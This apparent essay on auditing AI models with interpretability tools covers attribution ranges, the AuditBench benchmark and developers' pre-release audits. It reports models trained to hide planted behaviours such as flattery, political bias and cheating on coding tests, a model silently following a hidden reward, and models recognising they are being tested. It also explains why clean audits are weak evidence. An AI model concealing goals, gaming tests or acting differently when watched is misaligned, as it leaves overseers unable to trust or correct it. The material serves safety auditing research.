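An auditor could therefore already report that weakening this feature by a stated amount restores most of the correct answers on these questions. Both the attention analysis and the intervention also give good support to the claim that harm and refusal features contribute as a group. To claim that this one feature is responsible, the auditor would need the retrained dictionaries and the controls.

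### Reporting a set of attributions

When several attributions fit the evidence, the auditor can report all of them. In the hiring example, age is x₀, experience is x₀ + εx₁ and the score is x₀ + x₁. The joint attribution is 1 − 1/ε for age and 1/ε for experience, which gives −9 and +10 at ε = 0.1. If the auditor knows only that ε lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the attribution for age lies between −11.5 and −7.3, so it is certainly negative even though its size is uncertain.

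If the score also depends on how recent the applicant's software skills are, with a weight of 5, the auditor has to assume a limit on how much that recency changes with age. A limit of 0.2 per unit of age in either direction adds or subtracts up to 1, which widens the range to between −12.5 and −6.3. The auditor can still report a penalty, along with the two assumptions behind it.

The set of possible attributions is not always an interval. If ε could be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.15, the attribution for age is either below −5.7 or above +21, and at ε = 0 it does not exist. The evidence rules out every moderate effect but leaves the sign open, which an estimate with an ordinary margin of error would hide.

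Separate ranges for each attribution can also be misleading. With ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the range for experience is 8.3 to 12.5. The effect of both concepts rising together is exactly 1 for every possible ε, because changes in the two attributions cancel out. Someone who treated the two ranges as independent would conclude that this effect lies between −3.2 and +5.2. The auditor should therefore publish the pairs of attributions, or at least the range of their sum.

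Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, develops a set-valued method for a related problem. A language model assigns probabilities to phrases, such as "urgent review", but a hospital wants to know the probability that a patient needs urgent care. The method groups phrases by meaning, then uses cases with independently known probabilities to learn how the probabilities of the phrase groups relate to the probability the hospital wants.

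A service may reveal only some of the phrase probabilities. Suppose the urgent phrases it returns add up to 0.52, and it does not report how another 0.08 of the total probability is divided among phrases. The true figure for urgent phrases is then between 0.52 and 0.60. Dixon's method applies the inverse to this whole range rather than treating the missing probability as zero.

The inverse determines how much this uncertainty grows. In one of Dixon's examples, the phrase probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−aξ)), where ξ is the log-odds that the case is urgent and a measures how strongly the language model responds, so ξ = log(p/(1 − p))/a. With a = 1, the range of 0.52 to 0.60 for p gives a range of 0.08 to 0.41 for ξ, so the case is more likely than not to be urgent. If calibration could also be wrong by 0.02 in either direction, the range for ξ becomes 0 to 0.49, and the conclusion is no longer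 secure because 0 means even odds. With a = 0.05, changing p from 0.50 to 0.51 moves ξ by 0.8, twenty times as much as with a = 1.

Sometimes two separate values fit the data. If the phrases depend only on ξ², then ξ = 0.8 and ξ = −0.8 produce identical outputs, although one means urgent and the other routine. Their average, zero, does not fit the data.

Dixon's full recovery region accounts for errors in the learned relationship, noise in the new measurement, missing probabilities and the sensitivity of the inverse. Its coverage guarantee is "honest" in the statistical sense, meaning the region contains the true value at the stated rate for every case in a declared class. Coverage in Dixon's simulations agreed with the theory, and the method recovered known probabilities in held-out cases from two language models, using 520 scenarios about financial markets.

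A related test puts a confidence band around the inverse's sensitivity. The user can rely on the inverse if the whole band lies below an acceptable limit, but should not if the whole band lies above it. If the band crosses the limit, the case is unresolved, and Dixon shows that no method can eliminate all such cases. The appropriate response may then be to recalibrate, ask for human review or give no answer. An auditor could similarly decline to report an attribution's sign when the set contains both positive and negative values.

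The coverage guarantee is harder to transfer because it depends on reference cases with known answers. A hospital can assemble these, but nobody has a set of real hiring models with known attributions for age. Trying many seeds and penalties gives a range of results but does not guarantee that the range contains the true attribution. Models with planted behaviours are the closest substitute, and any coverage measured on them applies only to models that resemble them.

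A description in words can also fit a set of activations. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trains a decoder to model the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so ordinary training can't identify the more accurate description, but modeling the distribution can. On three families of language models, Chen's method kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary training while slowing the growth of unsupported details.

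### Audits with known answers

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. For their own benchmark, *AuditBench*, they made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

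The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses per run. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools did not use activations. One used a helper model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

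Tools that read or change activations helped on only one of the four kinds of model. The table shows their average effect on the success rate, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Examples of not confessing | Less than 1 point either way |
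| Documents describing the behaviour | Also penalised confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Also penalised confessions | −3.8 points |

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped considerably with one of the models that expressed scepticism whenever a user asked about specific laws to regulate AI. Using chat alone, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the auditor saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. The concept evidence was therefore valuable compared with ordinary conversation, but two behavioural tools that only used varied prompts did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

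In other cases the auditor had relevant evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

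These success rates measure how well the auditor generates hypotheses. A run with nine false guesses and one correct one counts as a success, so a high success rate does not make any single guess credible. Since every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, the results also do not show how often an auditor would accuse a model without one.

A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour like these, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing reduces the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent with chat alone, and to 4.5 per cent with the best tool. On the hardest kind of model, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, the probability would still be 8 per cent. Repeating the audit helps only if the tool sometimes works. No internal tool helped with a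 model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, so rerunning those tools would probably have missed the behaviour again.

Results are somewhat better for tools that describe activations in words. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and asked an automated auditor to find the motive. mpt.solutions' *Claude was always thinking ahead now we can read it* reports that the auditor succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts with other interpretability tools and in 12 to 15 per cent with descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditors with this tool could sometimes succeed without seeing the model's training data. The relative improvement is large, but an auditor that missed the motive at least 85 per cent of the time could not use a negative result as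 evidence that a model had no such motive.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model. To detect such changes, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor of a hiring system may not have.

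### Internal evidence in developers' audits

Developers now use concept evidence when they assess their own models before release. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used gradients to find features that influenced the output, including some named "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The gradients are evidence that these features affect the output, but not that their names are right.

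Concept-based evidence adds most where behavioural tests are hardest to interpret. A model may behave well in a test because it behaves well in general or because it has recognised the test. In one scenario, Claude could have blackmailed someone and did not. Its written answer expressed no suspicion, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Those descriptions make the behavioural result less reassuring than it would seem alone.

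*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that such descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The contrast shows that the tool doesn't produce these descriptions for every input. But benchmark problems differ from real conversations in many ways, and the tool might be reacting to their format. The comparison is evidence that something about tests can be decoded from the activations, but not that it changed the model's behaviour.

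Researchers have to intervene on the model to test that further claim. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and checked whether its behaviour changed. Google DeepMind researchers cite similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where they argue for choosing problems by their practical value. If harmful behaviour becomes more common under the intervention, the developer has learned something useful, even if suppressing other directions would have had the same effect. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still have recognised the test in some other way.

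In another case, a behavioural comparison had already shown that a reward function changed Claude's answer. Claude always gave an odd number when a user asked for one, but when the instructions included a function that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even one and didn't mention the reward. According to the description of its activations in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Claude also knew about the reward and suspected a test. An auditor could confidently report the function's effect, but would need separate evidence for the suspicion.

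### Where practice stands

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how neural networks produce their behaviour. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it has shifted over the past year to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

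One reason for the shift toward internal evidence is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. If the trend continues, internal evidence will become more valuable relative to the alternatives, even if it does not become more accurate. This is a good reason to use it alongside other monitors, but it does not make a single attribution strong enough to use in court.

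Imperfect attributions can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which sets out a five-stage method for analysing features, notes that unsupervised descriptions can bring up concepts the researcher did not anticipate. A hypothesis does not have to be unique or stable to be worth testing. If one lead in twenty is right and each takes an hour to check, an auditor can expect to find a real problem within a few days. The auditor leaves the wrong leads out of the report.

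A test can support an auditor's hypothesis only if it is independent of the evidence that suggested the hypothesis. If an auditor tests twenty false leads and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false finding is 64 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.0025 reduces the chance to about 5 per cent. The auditor should also use new inputs. If an SAE feature suggests that a hiring model penalises gaps in employment, the auditor can write new pairs of résumés with and without a gap and compare the scores. The result would hold even if another SAE had no such feature.
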